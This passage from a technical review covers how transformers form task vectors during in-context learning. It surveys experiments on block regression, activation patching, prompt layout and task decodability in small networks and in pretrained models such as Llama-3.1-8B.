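| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both blocks fit two demonstrations perfectly, and the third rules out the second block. In the full task, this takes five demonstrations. Even before the fifth, the demonstrations give some evidence about which block is correct, because a block that fits only with very large weights is unlikely.

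A network that has not learned the blocks can still make use of the zero weights. The lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, prefers solutions with few nonzero weights. According to Han and colleagues, the lasso's error approaches zero somewhere between 4 and 16 demonstrations.

The training loss covers the predictions for all 20 inputs in a prompt, so a network that needs fewer demonstrations lowers its loss at many positions. Without noise, fitting the demonstrations with the 16-weight vector of smallest norm would give 42% of the error of always guessing zero, averaged over the 20 predictions. A predictor given the block from the start would have 12.5%.

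### Clusters and algorithms change together

The network had 12 layers with eight attention heads each. Han and colleagues give its width as 128 in the main text and 256 in the appendix, and only 256 fits the 9.5 million parameters they list.

Although the four blocks are equally difficult, the network did not learn them at the same time. The error on one block dropped abruptly at around epoch 10 (an epoch is a fixed portion of training). The errors on the other three fell together in smaller drops at around epochs 10 and 40. At three points during this decline, Han and colleagues plotted the residual stream after layer 5 and compared the network's errors with those of known regression methods.

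| Point in training | States after layer 5 | Closest known method |
|---|---|---|
| First | Blocks not yet clearly separate | Weighted lasso over 16 weights |
| Second | One block apart, three still together | Beginning to switch to regression on 4 weights |
| Third | Four separate clusters | Regression on 4 weights |

The plots use UMAP, which, like t-SNE, can make clusters look cleaner than they are. Han and colleagues therefore also computed task decodability. For each hidden state, they found the ten most similar states in a labelled collection and guessed the task by majority vote. Task decodability is the share of correct guesses. It rose as the error fell. In the plots, the blocks separated clearly only from layer 5 on.

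The researchers then patched the state after layer 5 with the average state for a chosen block. At epoch 20, when one block had separated and three had not, swapping averages among the three merged blocks lowered the error slightly or left it unchanged. Swapping averages between the separate block and the other three raised the error sharply. At the end of training, patching in the average for any wrong block raised the error, and the correct block's average lowered it more clearly than before. The later layers therefore treated the three merged blocks alike at first and applied a different computation to each block once the clusters had separated.

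Averaging over many prompts removes the individual weights, so the patched vector identifies only the block. Patching in the vector for the right block helps because early in a prompt the network has too little evidence to identify the block by itself. The layers after layer 5 must still estimate the four weights from the demonstrations, whereas the vectors of Hendel and colleagues made a model perform a task with no demonstrations.

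Han and colleagues conclude that encoding the task and using it to choose a computation emerge together and depend on each other. This is plausible because marking the block in the hidden state lowers the loss only if later layers use the mark, and later layers can specialise only if the mark exists. But the evidence is mostly about timing, from a few points in training. The researchers did not hold back one process to see whether the other stalled, and they leave open whether the two reinforce each other. A test could slow one of them, as Gibson and colleagues did with the induction head.

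The staggered learning of the blocks is less general than their separation. In one of three repeat runs with different random seeds, the errors on all four blocks fell together. When blocks are equally difficult, chance probably decides which is learned first. A network trained on six blocks of four weights was much slower, separating one block after about 100 epochs, another after about 200 and the remaining four at around 300.

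### When tasks stay merged

Han and colleagues also tried eight overlapping sets of weights, four within the first eight coordinates and four within the last eight. Around epoch 5, the loss fell steeply and the hidden states split into two groups, one for each half of the coordinates. The four sets within each group remained mixed, and all eight sets had the same loss curve.

The researchers suggest that the network develops a shared algorithm for tasks that overlap. This cannot be the whole explanation if each set still has four weights, as in the main experiment. Knowing the group reduces the unknown weights from 16 to 8, and knowing the exact set would reduce them to 4, so further separation would have lowered the error. Training time may also matter, because the plots for this experiment end at epoch 50, while the network with six separate blocks needed about 300 epochs. A longer run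 would show whether overlap prevents separation or only delays it.

Sharing was clearer in a mixture of linear regression, sparse linear regression, quadratic regression and a variant that passes the linear output through a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones. The researchers removed attention heads one at a time and found that all the families except the quadratic one use the same heads. They conclude that these families share one algorithm and do not form distinct task vectors.

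The mathematics of averaging makes this plausible. With normally distributed inputs, the average of $y\,x$ points along the weight vector $w$ even if a leaky ReLU has changed the outputs, so the same pooling works for all three families. If the outputs are purely quadratic, $x$ and $-x$ have the same output, so $y\,x$ averages to zero and the network needs a different method. Removing any single head from the mixture network had little effect, but this could also mean that several heads do the same job. In the four-block network, by contrast, particular heads mattered for particular blocks.

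Another mixture of tasks, combining linear, cubic and sinusoidal regression, did produce separate clusters. These cases suggest that separate task vectors form when the tasks need different computations. If one procedure works for all of them, training does little to separate their representations. The Markov networks of Gibson and colleagues fit this pattern, since each chain has its own transition table and its own cluster of task vectors.

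Tasks that share a procedure but differ in one number can have distinct but related representations. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studies tasks that differ only in the offset $k$ they add. With 4, 8 or 16 offsets, the task vectors lie along a line in order of $k$. The vector then acts as a parameter of one shared computation instead of selecting among several.

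*Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) reports that training on several in-context tasks at once shortens the early period in which the loss barely decreases. The paper attributes this to a structure shared by the tasks, which the network learns faster when more tasks require it.

### A proof for word pairs

These experiments don't prove that gradient descent has to produce a task vector. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves such a result for a small network and prompts like "Japan Tokyo France Paris China". It starts from the observation that, in GPT-2 medium, adding one task vector to a country's internal vector gives approximately its capital's vector.

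Their model of the data builds in this arithmetic. Each of $K$ tasks has a task direction $a_k$, such as "capital", and an item direction $b_k$. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. A word and its answer are

$$x = 0.1\,a_k + s\,b_k, \qquad y = a_k + s\,b_k,$$

with a little random noise in the prompt's vectors. The sign $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so each task has only two items. Words and demonstrated answers can also contain directions from other tasks, since "Apple" could suggest a colour or a species, but only the direction $a_k$ is common to the whole prompt.

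The network has one layer of softmax attention, in which the last token attends to all earlier ones:

$$h_0 = \sum_{l<L} \pi_l\, W_V T_l, \qquad h = \frac{h_0}{\lVert h_0\rVert} + T_L.$$

Here $T_l$ is the vector of token $l$, $\pi_l$ is its attention weight and $T_L$ is the query. Dividing by the length of $h_0$ is a simple form of layer normalisation, and the added $T_L$ is the residual connection. The normalised $h_0$ is the task vector. Gradient descent trains $W_V$ and the two matrices that determine the attention weights, starting from random values.

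The score of each possible next token is the dot product of its vector with $h$. The loss is the cross-entropy between the softmax of these scores and the correct token, plus a penalty on large weights. The vocabulary contains seven vectors for each task (two words, two answers, the task direction alone, and the item direction with either sign) and many unrelated tokens. At test time, an answer counts as correct only if it has the highest score.

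For the query $x = 0.1a - b$, the right answer is $a - b$. The table gives the scores after adding either a clean task vector or one that also contains the opposite item.

| Vector added to the query | Right answer | Task word $a$ | Query word |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.48 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

With the clean vector, the network gives the right answer by a wide margin. The contaminated vector cancels much of the query item, and the network outputs the task word. In the example, it would answer "capital" instead of naming a city.

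### Why the form of the training data matters

Bu and colleagues prove that the training data determines whether the vector is clean. They compare training on demonstration prompts with training on single sentences such as "What is the capital of Japan? Tokyo". In each sentence, one of the tokens before the query is the task direction $a_k$ plus noise, and the others are irrelevant.

A network trained on demonstration prompts keeps a constant error rate on such prompts because its vector contains both task and item directions. Surprisingly, a network trained on single questions can reach any desired error rate on demonstration prompts, given enough demonstrations, low enough noise and enough training. Its vector has a substantial component along the right task direction and almost none along any other direction in the vocabulary.

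The difference comes from what attention reads during training. In a question, no token before the query contains an item direction, so $W_V$ learns to pass on the task direction and little else. In a demonstration prompt, the earlier words and answers contain item directions. Some items occur slightly more often than others in a random training sample, and $W_V$ learns to add the more frequent items to its output regardless of the query.

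The proof requires at least one item whose frequency is 0.5% away from its expected value. This imbalance is almost certain in a small sample but not in a very large one, so the failure might disappear with abundant data. The proof also does not apply to transformers in general. Han et al. and Gibson et al. trained deeper networks only on sequences of examples, and these networks learned useful task vectors.

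For training on questions, the proof follows two quantities. One is how strongly $W_V$ passes on the task direction, and the other is how strongly attention prefers tokens that contain it. At first, random weights determine the length of $h_0$. The strength of $W_V$ along the task direction then grows at a steady rate, and the preference of attention grows faster and faster. Later, the task direction itself dominates the length of $h_0$. Normalisation divides the gradient by this length, so an update to the strength $c$ has roughly the form

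$$c \leftarrow c + \frac{\text{constant}}{c},$$

and $c$ grows only as the square root of the training time. The difficulty of the proof lies in bounding both quantities at once, since each affects the other's gradient.

In simulations with two tasks and 200 training examples, the error of the network trained on questions quickly fell to zero. Networks trained on demonstrations, either as word pairs or as whole questions with answers, still had an error of about 0.2 after 5,000 epochs. The simulations support the predicted contrast but are not a close test of the theorem, which assumes a large number of tasks.

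### New combinations and built-in knowledge

The network trained on questions can form its task vector from demonstrations alone. Adding this vector to any query for the same task gives the right answer with arbitrarily small error. This theorem formalizes the patching result of Hendel and colleagues.

The vector also works for items that never appeared in training, because the query's own item direction passes through the residual connection and the attention layer contributes only the task. The theorem covers new tasks whose directions are combinations of the trained ones with no negative weights, such as $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$, but not tasks in an entirely new direction. It also requires the new task directions to be perpendicular to one another, so no trained direction can appear in two of them.

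A prompt can involve up to three tasks. When it involves more than one, Bu and colleagues expect the network to form a weighted mixture of the task directions, and they compare the weights to posterior probabilities. This mixture resembles those that Yan and colleagues measured, but Bu and colleagues do not derive that the weights equal the posterior. The weights come from attention, which could also produce a mixture by averaging tokens from different tasks.

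The word vectors already contain most of what the network needs. Before training starts, the vector for "Tokyo" shares its item direction with "Japan", and the task directions exist and are perpendicular. Training only has to move the right direction to the query, without learning any capitals or creating any task directions. The theory by Bu and colleagues therefore describes how a network retrieves a task representation, whereas the four-block network had to build one. They acknowledge that their theory covers only single-token answers and does not explain how task vectors emerge in the deeper layers of a transformer.

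### A subspace that all tasks share

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, ask what a network gains if all its tasks vary in only a few directions. They study linear regression in which every weight vector has the form $w = U\beta$. All tasks share the matrix $U$, which has $r$ perpendicular columns, while the $r$ entries of $\beta$ vary by task. The input dimension $d$ can be much larger than $r$.

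Their theorem concerns ridge regression, not a trained transformer, and splits the prediction error into two parts. The first is the error in estimating $\beta$, which depends on $r$ but not on $d$. With $N$ demonstrations, it shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{r}/N$ without noise, and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ adds about $\sigma\sqrt{r/N}$. The second is leakage, which arises because ridge regression also puts weight on irrelevant input directions. The bound on leakage grows with the total variance of the inputs in those directions.

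If the inputs vary equally in all directions, as in Han and colleagues' experiment, ordinary ridge regression needs as many demonstrations for weights in the shared subspace as for arbitrary weights. A predictor that uses $U$ has no leakage, so the network needs fewer demonstrations only if training has taught it to store $U$.

Tang and colleagues also show when $U$ can be recovered from the data. With standard normal inputs, the average of $y\,x$ over the examples of one task is that task's $w$, and the averages from $r$ independent tasks span the subspace. Averaging over all tasks gives zero, because positive and negative weights cancel, so this method needs examples grouped by task, as they are in prompts. Without noise, the subspace can in principle also be recovered from ungrouped examples, because the average of $y^2 x x^\top$ over all tasks is $rI + 2UU^\top$.

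The four-block tasks do not fit this model. Each weight vector has only four nonzero entries, but the four blocks together span all 16 dimensions, so knowing the shared subspace would not help. Separate clusters do help, because they identify which of the four subspaces applies to the current prompt.

Tang and colleagues looked for a compact task representation in Llama-3-8B, using 34 factual relations such as country to capital. In the hidden state after layer 30 of 32, they found the 73 directions, out of 4,096, that varied most strongly with the output vectors of the correct answers. Accuracy was 40.0% without the demonstrations' information and 66.0% with a normal 12-demonstration prompt. Patching in only those 73 directions from the normal run raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, which recovers 78.8% of the difference. Patching in all the other directions left it at 40.0%.

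Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the task in a small subspace, without claiming that the whole computation is low-dimensional. But the patched directions may carry the answer more than the task, because the researchers chose them for their relation to the answer tokens, in a layer close to the output, and both runs had the same query. The 73 directions can also encode more than the identity of the relation, since the averages of 34 relations differ along at most 33 directions. Patching the same directions into a prompt with a different query would distinguish between these two possibilities, because a task vector should then give the answer to the new query.

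## Effects of prompt layout, depth and context length

A two-layer network trained on Markov chains and a 12-layer network trained on block regression both developed task vectors under ordinary training. Yang and colleagues found that whether task vectors form depends on the prompt and the network. They trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch with different prompt layouts, depths and context lengths, then tested whether a copied activation could replace the demonstrations.

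### Replacing the demonstrations with one activation

The standard network has three layers, four attention heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It uses causal softmax attention but no position codes, which normally mark each token's place in the sequence. Training used 76.8 million prompts with up to 63 demonstrations each.

The main task is linear regression in six dimensions. The generator picks one of six normal distributions at random and draws the weight vector $w$ from it. Each distribution's centre has a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the others. A prompt has the form $z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{test}}$, where $z$ is a placeholder token with a learned embedding. The test follows the patching procedure of Hendel and colleagues but needs no dummy query. It takes the vector from the last output, $y_k$, of a prompt without a query and inserts it at the placeholder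 in $z, x_{\text{test}}$.

The researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the lowest error. The inserted vector can reach the query only through attention, so at least one layer must follow the insertion.

The mean squared error was about 0.25 with the inserted vector and about 1.2 for guessing. The full prompt still gave a lower error than the vector.

Yang and colleagues give the variance of each weight around its centre as 1/4, but an error of 1.2 fits a standard deviation of 1/4. With that standard deviation, the best guess without demonstrations has an error of 1.21, and a vector that identified only the right distribution out of the six would leave an error of 0.375. The measured error is lower, so the vector must also contain some information about the exact weights.

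However, the result depends on combining 50 prompts for the same task. With one prompt, the inserted vector did no better than guessing, and the error fell steadily as the number of prompts grew. Yang and colleagues explain that more prompts give a purer vector, which implies that they average over the prompts. The network itself has only one prompt, so if the vector from that prompt is too noisy to be useful alone, the network probably relies on other activations as well.

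In one second-layer head, each input token attends mostly to the output just before it, and each output token attends to itself and the previous output. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a running summary of the task that the network updates with every demonstration. But each layer reads only what the layer below has produced, so this chain moves information forward by one demonstration per layer. Three layers would cover only the last few demonstrations, so other heads must collect evidence from further back.

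### Prompt layout

Yang and colleagues compared three layouts, using the token $z$ for both the placeholder and the separator.

| Prompt | Source of the vector | Prompt for the test | Inserted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$ | Placeholder and outputs | $z, x_{\text{test}}$ | Better than guessing |
| $x_1, z, y_1, x_2, z, y_2, \dots$ | Separators | $x_{\text{test}}, z$ | Close to guessing |
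| $z, x_1, z, y_1, x_2, z, y_2, \dots$ | Placeholder and outputs | $z, x_{\text{test}}, z$ | Close to guessing |

A task vector appeared only when inputs and outputs alternated directly. With separators, taking the vector from the outputs did not help.

To check whether the extraction method caused the failure, the researchers tried three others. One adds the difference between the activations with and without demonstrations. Another adds only the main direction of such differences. The third learns how to mix the saved activation with the original one at each layer. The researchers found a task vector with all four methods in the alternating layout, and with none of them in the other two layouts.

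In the alternating layout, the activations at the outputs began to cluster by task after the second layer, although the clusters overlapped. The three weight vectors in this test were the centres of three of the six distributions, which makes them easier to tell apart than typical tasks. In the layout with separators but no placeholder, the activations at the separators were nearly identical across tasks and numbers of demonstrations.

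### Depth, width and context length

Yang and colleagues trained networks with three to eight layers on regression in four to nine dimensions. Task vectors were clearest with four to seven dimensions and three to five layers, though even then they were often noisy. In six dimensions, no single layer of the five- and six-layer networks gave a vector that worked reliably.

They suggest that a deeper network can approximate the least-squares solution directly during the forward pass, so it has less need to store the task. This is plausible in theory because extra layers can refine a prediction through more steps of gradient descent without any activation holding the weights. The task information could also still be present but divided among layers. If every layer reads a few more numbers from the demonstrations, as in the theory of Raj and Reddy, an activation from one layer holds only part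 of that information.

Widening the residual stream from 64 to 256 dimensions made the task vector less distinct in regression but clearer in the nine modular offset tasks. A network can store the offset tasks and then needs only to identify the right one, whereas regression has infinitely many tasks and a direct method of solving them.

The vector was also clearest at a particular context length, just before the loss on the full prompt levelled off. With five dimensions and four layers, and with seven dimensions and four to six layers, the inserted vector worked best after about four demonstrations. With more demonstrations, its error rose again until the vector did no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues propose that the network first learns the task in a compact form and later spreads the information over the context.

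Each $w$ comes from one of seven distributions, which suggests a more specific explanation. Four demonstrations cannot determine seven weights, but they give evidence about which distribution produced $w$. The early vector may therefore mostly identify the distribution, which is a form of task retrieval. The network would then switch to computing the exact weights, possibly by a method that stores no summary. One could test this by checking whether the inserted vector's predictions after four demonstrations match those of a predictor that knows only the distribution.

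Yang and colleagues made the vector more stable by letting each token attend to only the most recent three, five or seven tokens. In a five-layer network with six-dimensional inputs, the inserted vector then worked at every context length, whereas with full attention it became less effective after the first few demonstrations. Limiting attention made predictions from the full prompt slightly worse.

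This partly results from the limited attention window. Five layers with a three-token window reach back only ten tokens, or about five demonstrations, so the network uses about the same amount of evidence in a long prompt as in a short one. Information from further back than one window also has to pass through intermediate activations, which favors storing a summary in them.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, found a similar lack of localisation in the regression networks trained by Garg and colleagues. Hendel and colleagues' method does not apply to these networks because their prompts have no separators. Saglam and colleagues tested other methods, including function vectors, on prompts longer than any in training, where the networks' predictions become inaccurate because the later position codes are untrained. None of the resulting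 vectors restored accuracy.

They then computed a separate vector for each layer as a weighted sum of its heads' average outputs, choosing the weights by gradient descent. This restored accuracy, which fits the idea that task information is spread over many heads and layers. But the weights were trained on the long prompts, so they may partly compensate for the untrained position codes.

### Where the vector forms

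The best layer differed between tasks.

| Task | Network | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, $y = w \cdot x$ | 3 layers, width 64 | 2 |
| Sinusoidal regression, $y = \sin(w \cdot x)$ | 6 layers, width 64 | 3 |
| Modular offset | Width 256 | 5 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the task vector's location depends on how much computation remains after the network has identified the task. In linear regression, the network only has to multiply $w$ by the query, which one layer can do. The sinusoidal task needs another step and therefore more layers.

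The modular offsets do not fit this explanation well. Multiplying and adding modulo 1,000 does not seem easier than taking a sine, yet the vector forms late. The comparison also confounds the effects of task and network size. The linear result is weak evidence of where a task vector forms, because layer 2 of 3 is the last layer whose output the query can attend to.

### A loss that rewards a usable vector

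Since ordinary training often failed to produce a clean vector, Yang and colleagues added the insertion test to the training loss. They choose a layer $l$ in advance and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\,\ell\big(M_\theta(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M_\theta([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, h_i^{l}),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big].$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $f$ is the task, and $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction. The prompt $P_i$ contains $i$ demonstrations followed by the input $x_{i+1}$. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next output. In the second, the network receives only the placeholder and a new query, with $h_i^l$, the activation at the $i$-th output after layer $l$, inserted at the placeholder. Yang and colleagues call this term the task vector prompting loss. It trains the early layers to produce a summary and the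 later layers to use it.

The experiments tested the method on 8-layer networks, with $l$ set to 1, 3, 5 or 7. Without the extra term, the inserted vector did little better than guessing on any of the three tasks. With it, the error came close to that of the full prompt, unless the chosen layer was one of the first. One layer is probably too few to summarise the demonstrations. Accuracy on full prompts stayed about the same.

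An 8-layer network can therefore encode the task in one activation with almost no loss in performance, but ordinary training does not lead it to do so. The training loss depends only on the predictions, so it does not favor a compact summary over a method that spreads the information across several activations.

The extra term also reduced the number of prompts needed. In the three-layer network on linear regression, a vector based on five prompts did about as well as the full prompt. The network trained in the ordinary way was still slightly worse with 50 prompts.

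### Altered tasks

Yang and colleagues also asked whether forcing the network through one vector helps on prompts unlike those in training.

- Networks trained on linear regression received demonstrations of a quadratic function, $y = w \cdot (x \circ x)$, where $x \circ x$ squares every entry of $x$. Forming the vector at layer 5 or 7 gave slightly lower errors than ordinary training.
- Networks trained on $\sin(w \cdot x)$ received demonstrations of $\sqrt{w \cdot x}$. Networks with a task vector adapted better, depending on the layer.
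- Networks trained on modular offsets received prompts in which the task changed at the sixth position. Here the extra loss helped considerably, which suggests that these networks were better at ignoring the outdated demonstrations.

In further tests with outliers, noisy outputs and a logistic function, the networks trained on linear regression with the vector at layer 7 did as well as the ordinary ones or slightly better, but they did worse when the researchers scaled up the weights.

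These gains are less impressive than they sound because the researchers tried four layers for each task, and the best layer varied, so the best of four networks had more chances to beat the single ordinary one. The slightly lower error on the quadratic task also may not mean that the network learned anything about that task. Since $y\,x$ averages to zero for quadratic outputs, a network could lower its error just by making smaller predictions.

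### Two formal languages

Yang and colleagues then used two collections of artificial languages, in which no fixed function maps inputs to outputs. In GINC, which Xie and colleagues built for their Bayesian account, each document comes from one of five hidden Markov models with a 100-token vocabulary. Yang and colleagues inserted 192 dummy tokens, written as hyphens, at random places in documents of 576 tokens. They trained an 8-layer network on next-token prediction and used the extra loss to form a vector at the hyphens after layer 5. Each test prompt consisted of short pieces from one of the five models, with a hyphen before the last token of each piece.

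The second collection, RegBench, uses finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states according to the tokens they read. Training sequences came from 100 automata, each with up to 20 states and up to 10 possible next tokens per state. Each prompt contained 32 strings from one automaton, with a marker before the last token of each string. A prediction counted as correct if the automaton allowed that token next.

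In both collections, the network with the extra loss did better with both ordinary prompts and inserted vectors. On RegBench, the improvement was slight for ordinary prompts and large for inserted vectors. The network was also more robust when some tokens were wrong or some strings came from a different source. Each vector came from a single prompt, whereas the regression vectors were averaged.

This was probably easier than regression for two reasons. With five or 100 sources, the vector only has to indicate which source is in use, and the weights can store the rest. The extra loss also gave the network more examples to learn from, since every training sequence came with a new short sequence from the same source. A network trained on the same extra sequences without the inserted vector would show how much of the improvement on ordinary prompts came from the vector.

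### The clash over separators

Dong and colleagues derive task vectors at separator tokens, while Yang and colleagues found them only when the prompt had no separators. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiment could not have detected the vectors that the theory predicts.

First, according to the theory, blends in the separators lower the loss only if training randomly deletes tokens, which Yang and colleagues' training procedure does not do. A network with empty separators would therefore be consistent with the theory.

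Second, Yang and colleagues' test would probably miss a blended demonstration even if one were present. For a fixed $w$, the input and output sums in a blend both average to zero over random prompts, because the inputs do. Averaging the activations from 50 prompts would erase these sums, and plots of the activations would show the same cloud of points for every task. Without averaging, one blend gives only one equation for six unknown weights, so most of the error would remain. Yang and colleagues also compare their inserted vector with the full prompt, a much higher standard than that of Dong and colleagues, who counted theirs as a success because it matched a single demonstration.

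The networks also differ in ways that could matter:

| | Dong and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Linear, and tokens also read later ones | Softmax, and tokens read only earlier ones |
| Position codes | A separate code for every position | None |
| Weights | Restricted to a chosen form | Unrestricted |

Position codes may be the most important of these. In the theory, they join each input to its output and set the weights of the blends. Two-way attention needs them to tell which output belongs to which input. Causal attention gives some information about order without them, since each token can attend to a different number of earlier ones. But the separators are identical tokens, and each one adds a step between an input and its output, which may make it harder to match inputs to outputs. Training Yang and colleagues' network on the separator layout with position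 codes would test this directly.

Yang and colleagues suggest instead that a pretrained language model has learned from ordinary text what an arrow means and uses it as a place to summarise the task. In a network trained from scratch, inputs and outputs always occupy the same places, so the separator is just an extra token with no meaning. Yang and colleagues' results on formal languages weaken this explanation, because the hyphens in GINC also have no meaning, yet they held a usable task vector once the loss rewarded it. An arrow's meaning may make such a vector more likely, but the vector can form without it.

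Pretrained models seem to use both arrows and output tokens, at different stages. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that information gathers at the answers in the demonstrations before the model makes its prediction. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) decomposed the activations of Gemma-1 2B, a small Google model, into simpler components. The components that detect a completed task had 97% of their activity on output tokens, while those that prepare to carry out the task had 90% on arrows.

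Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested the role of the separators in the newer Gemma-2 2B. They cut the connections to and from every separator except the last, substituting activations from prompts of random words. Accuracy hardly changed on five simple tasks. The model combined each input and output at the output token, then collected the results at the final separator. The output tokens thus act much as they do in Yang and colleagues' network, and the final separator is where Hendel and colleagues took their vectors. In Dong and colleagues' main analysis, every arrow contributes equally, which was not the case in these five tasks.

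Earlier separators did matter when the demonstrations were ambiguous. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the present and past, and so look like examples of copying. The full model answered 95% of these prompts correctly, but accuracy fell to 85% without the connections through the earlier separators.

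## Task representations measured in pretrained models

In the small networks, hidden states form separate groups for tasks that need different computations, and a prompt's hidden state moves towards its task's group as evidence accumulates. If pretrained language models infer tasks in a similar way, their hidden states should show both patterns. Han and colleagues measured how well the groups separate, and Yan and colleagues measured how the states move.

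### Task decodability

Han and colleagues used two families of six tasks. Within a family, all inputs look alike, so the model can identify the task only from how the outputs relate to the inputs.

In the part-of-speech family, the input is a sentence from the *Wall Street Journal* and the output is its first noun, adjective, verb, adverb, preposition or pronoun. In the bitwise family, the input is a pair of five-digit binary numbers and the output combines them digit by digit with a logical operator. For 01100 and 01010, AND gives 01000, OR gives 01110 and XOR gives 00110. NAND, NOR and XNOR flip every digit of these results. Each family also has a null task, in which the output is random.

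Han and colleagues scored how well the hidden states separate these tasks using task decodability, the measure from their synthetic experiment. It is the share of states whose task is also the most common one among the ten nearest other states. They used the state at the last token before the answer, from 100 prompts per task. Random guessing would score about 0.15. They computed the score at every layer and kept the layer with the highest score. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this was layer 15 for parts of speech and layer 13 for bitwise operators. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors also worked best in the middle of the network.

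With four demonstrations, average decodability was 0.68 for parts of speech and only 0.43 for bitwise operators. The bitwise prompts contain enough information for a higher score. Four demonstrations contain 20 pairs of digits, and if the digits are random, someone who knew the list of operators could pick the right one more than 99% of the time.

The results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages do not show. With ten demonstrations, the states for AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed distinct clusters, while those for XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions still overlapped with the null task. Han and colleagues suggest that the model encodes AND and OR better because they are more common in ordinary language.

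Tasks with higher decodability also tended to have higher accuracy. This trend also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, in three Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and in an 8-billion-parameter Mamba model, which reads text with a running state instead of attention. Han and colleagues show the trend with lines fitted to only a handful of tasks each, and they give no correlation coefficient. The trend is also observational. Tasks that are common in the training text could be easier both to recognise and to carry out, even if neither ability depended on the other.

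### Patching well-separated and overlapping tasks

Han and colleagues therefore patched in the average state for either the correct task or the null task at the layer with the best decodability, and measured the change in accuracy.

| Tasks | Correct task's average | Null task's average |
|---|---|---|
| Well separated, such as nouns, verbs, AND and OR | Up to about 14% better | Up to about 15% worse |
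| Overlapping with the null task, such as XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions | About 2% better | About 6% worse |

This is causal evidence that the later layers use the task information in these states. Han and colleagues also interpret the difference between the two groups as a sign that separation makes task vectors effective, but the method itself produces part of that difference. If a task's states overlap with those of the null task, the two averages are nearly the same vector, so inserting one instead of the other has little effect.

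### Fine-tuning early and late layers

If the early layers encode the task and the later ones carry it out, fine-tuning the early layers should help more. Han and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning either the first ten or the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples from one family of tasks. For comparison, they gave the original model prompts that named the task, such as "Find the first noun in the sentence."

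| Model | Part-of-speech decodability | Part-of-speech accuracy | Bitwise decodability | Bitwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the first ten layers worked much better on both families and also raised decodability. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, because changing these layers could also improve how the model reads sentences or digits, which would benefit every later layer.

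Han and colleagues measured decodability in layers before the last ten, so training the last ten could not have changed the decodability score. Yet this training raised bitwise accuracy by 40 points. The later layers must therefore have been able to identify the operator in most cases, either by attending to the demonstrations or by using information in the middle layers that a nearest-neighbour test misses.

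Such a test can miss a lot because it weighs all directions of the hidden state equally, and the task may affect only a few of them. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, can pick out those few. In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), linear probes identified the type of task in an instruction with more than 98% accuracy, although two-dimensional plots did not fully show the separation between types. This was true of models both before and after instruction tuning.

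The last row of the table gives the clearest reason not to treat decodability as a measure of ability. Naming the task gave slightly higher part-of-speech decodability (0.97) than fine-tuning the first layers, but about half the accuracy. Han and colleagues caution that the score may partly reflect the different wording of the prompts, since bitwise decodability was already high in the earliest layers. Even if the model identified the task, it still had to find the first adverb in a sentence.

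### Separation without use

A similar gap appears when researchers group hidden states by the correct answer instead of by task. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied classification tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They distinguish two properties of the hidden states at the query. Separability is how accurately a linear classifier can tell the classes apart, and alignment is how well the direction separating the classes matches the direction the decoder uses to choose between the answer words. They prove that separability sets an upper limit on the model's accuracy, which the model reaches only if the states are also aligned.

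In Llama 2 70B, eight demonstrations raised accuracy by about 80 points but hardly changed separability. The model already represented positive and negative reviews differently without demonstrations, and the demonstrations mainly moved this difference into the direction that produces the right words. Going from 4 to 24 demonstrations steadily increased alignment but barely increased separability.

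A network's hidden states can also contain information that doesn't affect its predictions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small networks trained on nested brackets. Probes could read three variables from the hidden states, including the nesting depth, but only one of them, the identity of the innermost open bracket, affected the predictions. Removing the directions that encoded the other two had almost no effect.

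Probes and decoders can also miss task information that a state carries. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer states that changed the model's answer when patched, although probes recovered little about the count from them. For language models, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared function vectors with a method that applies the model's decoder directly to intermediate states. On country-to-capital prompts in one Llama model, the model answered correctly 88% of the time with the function vector, but the decoder recovered the right answer from intermediate states only 5.6% of the time. Decodability alone therefore does not show whether a model uses the task information in a state.

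### How decodability changes during pretraining

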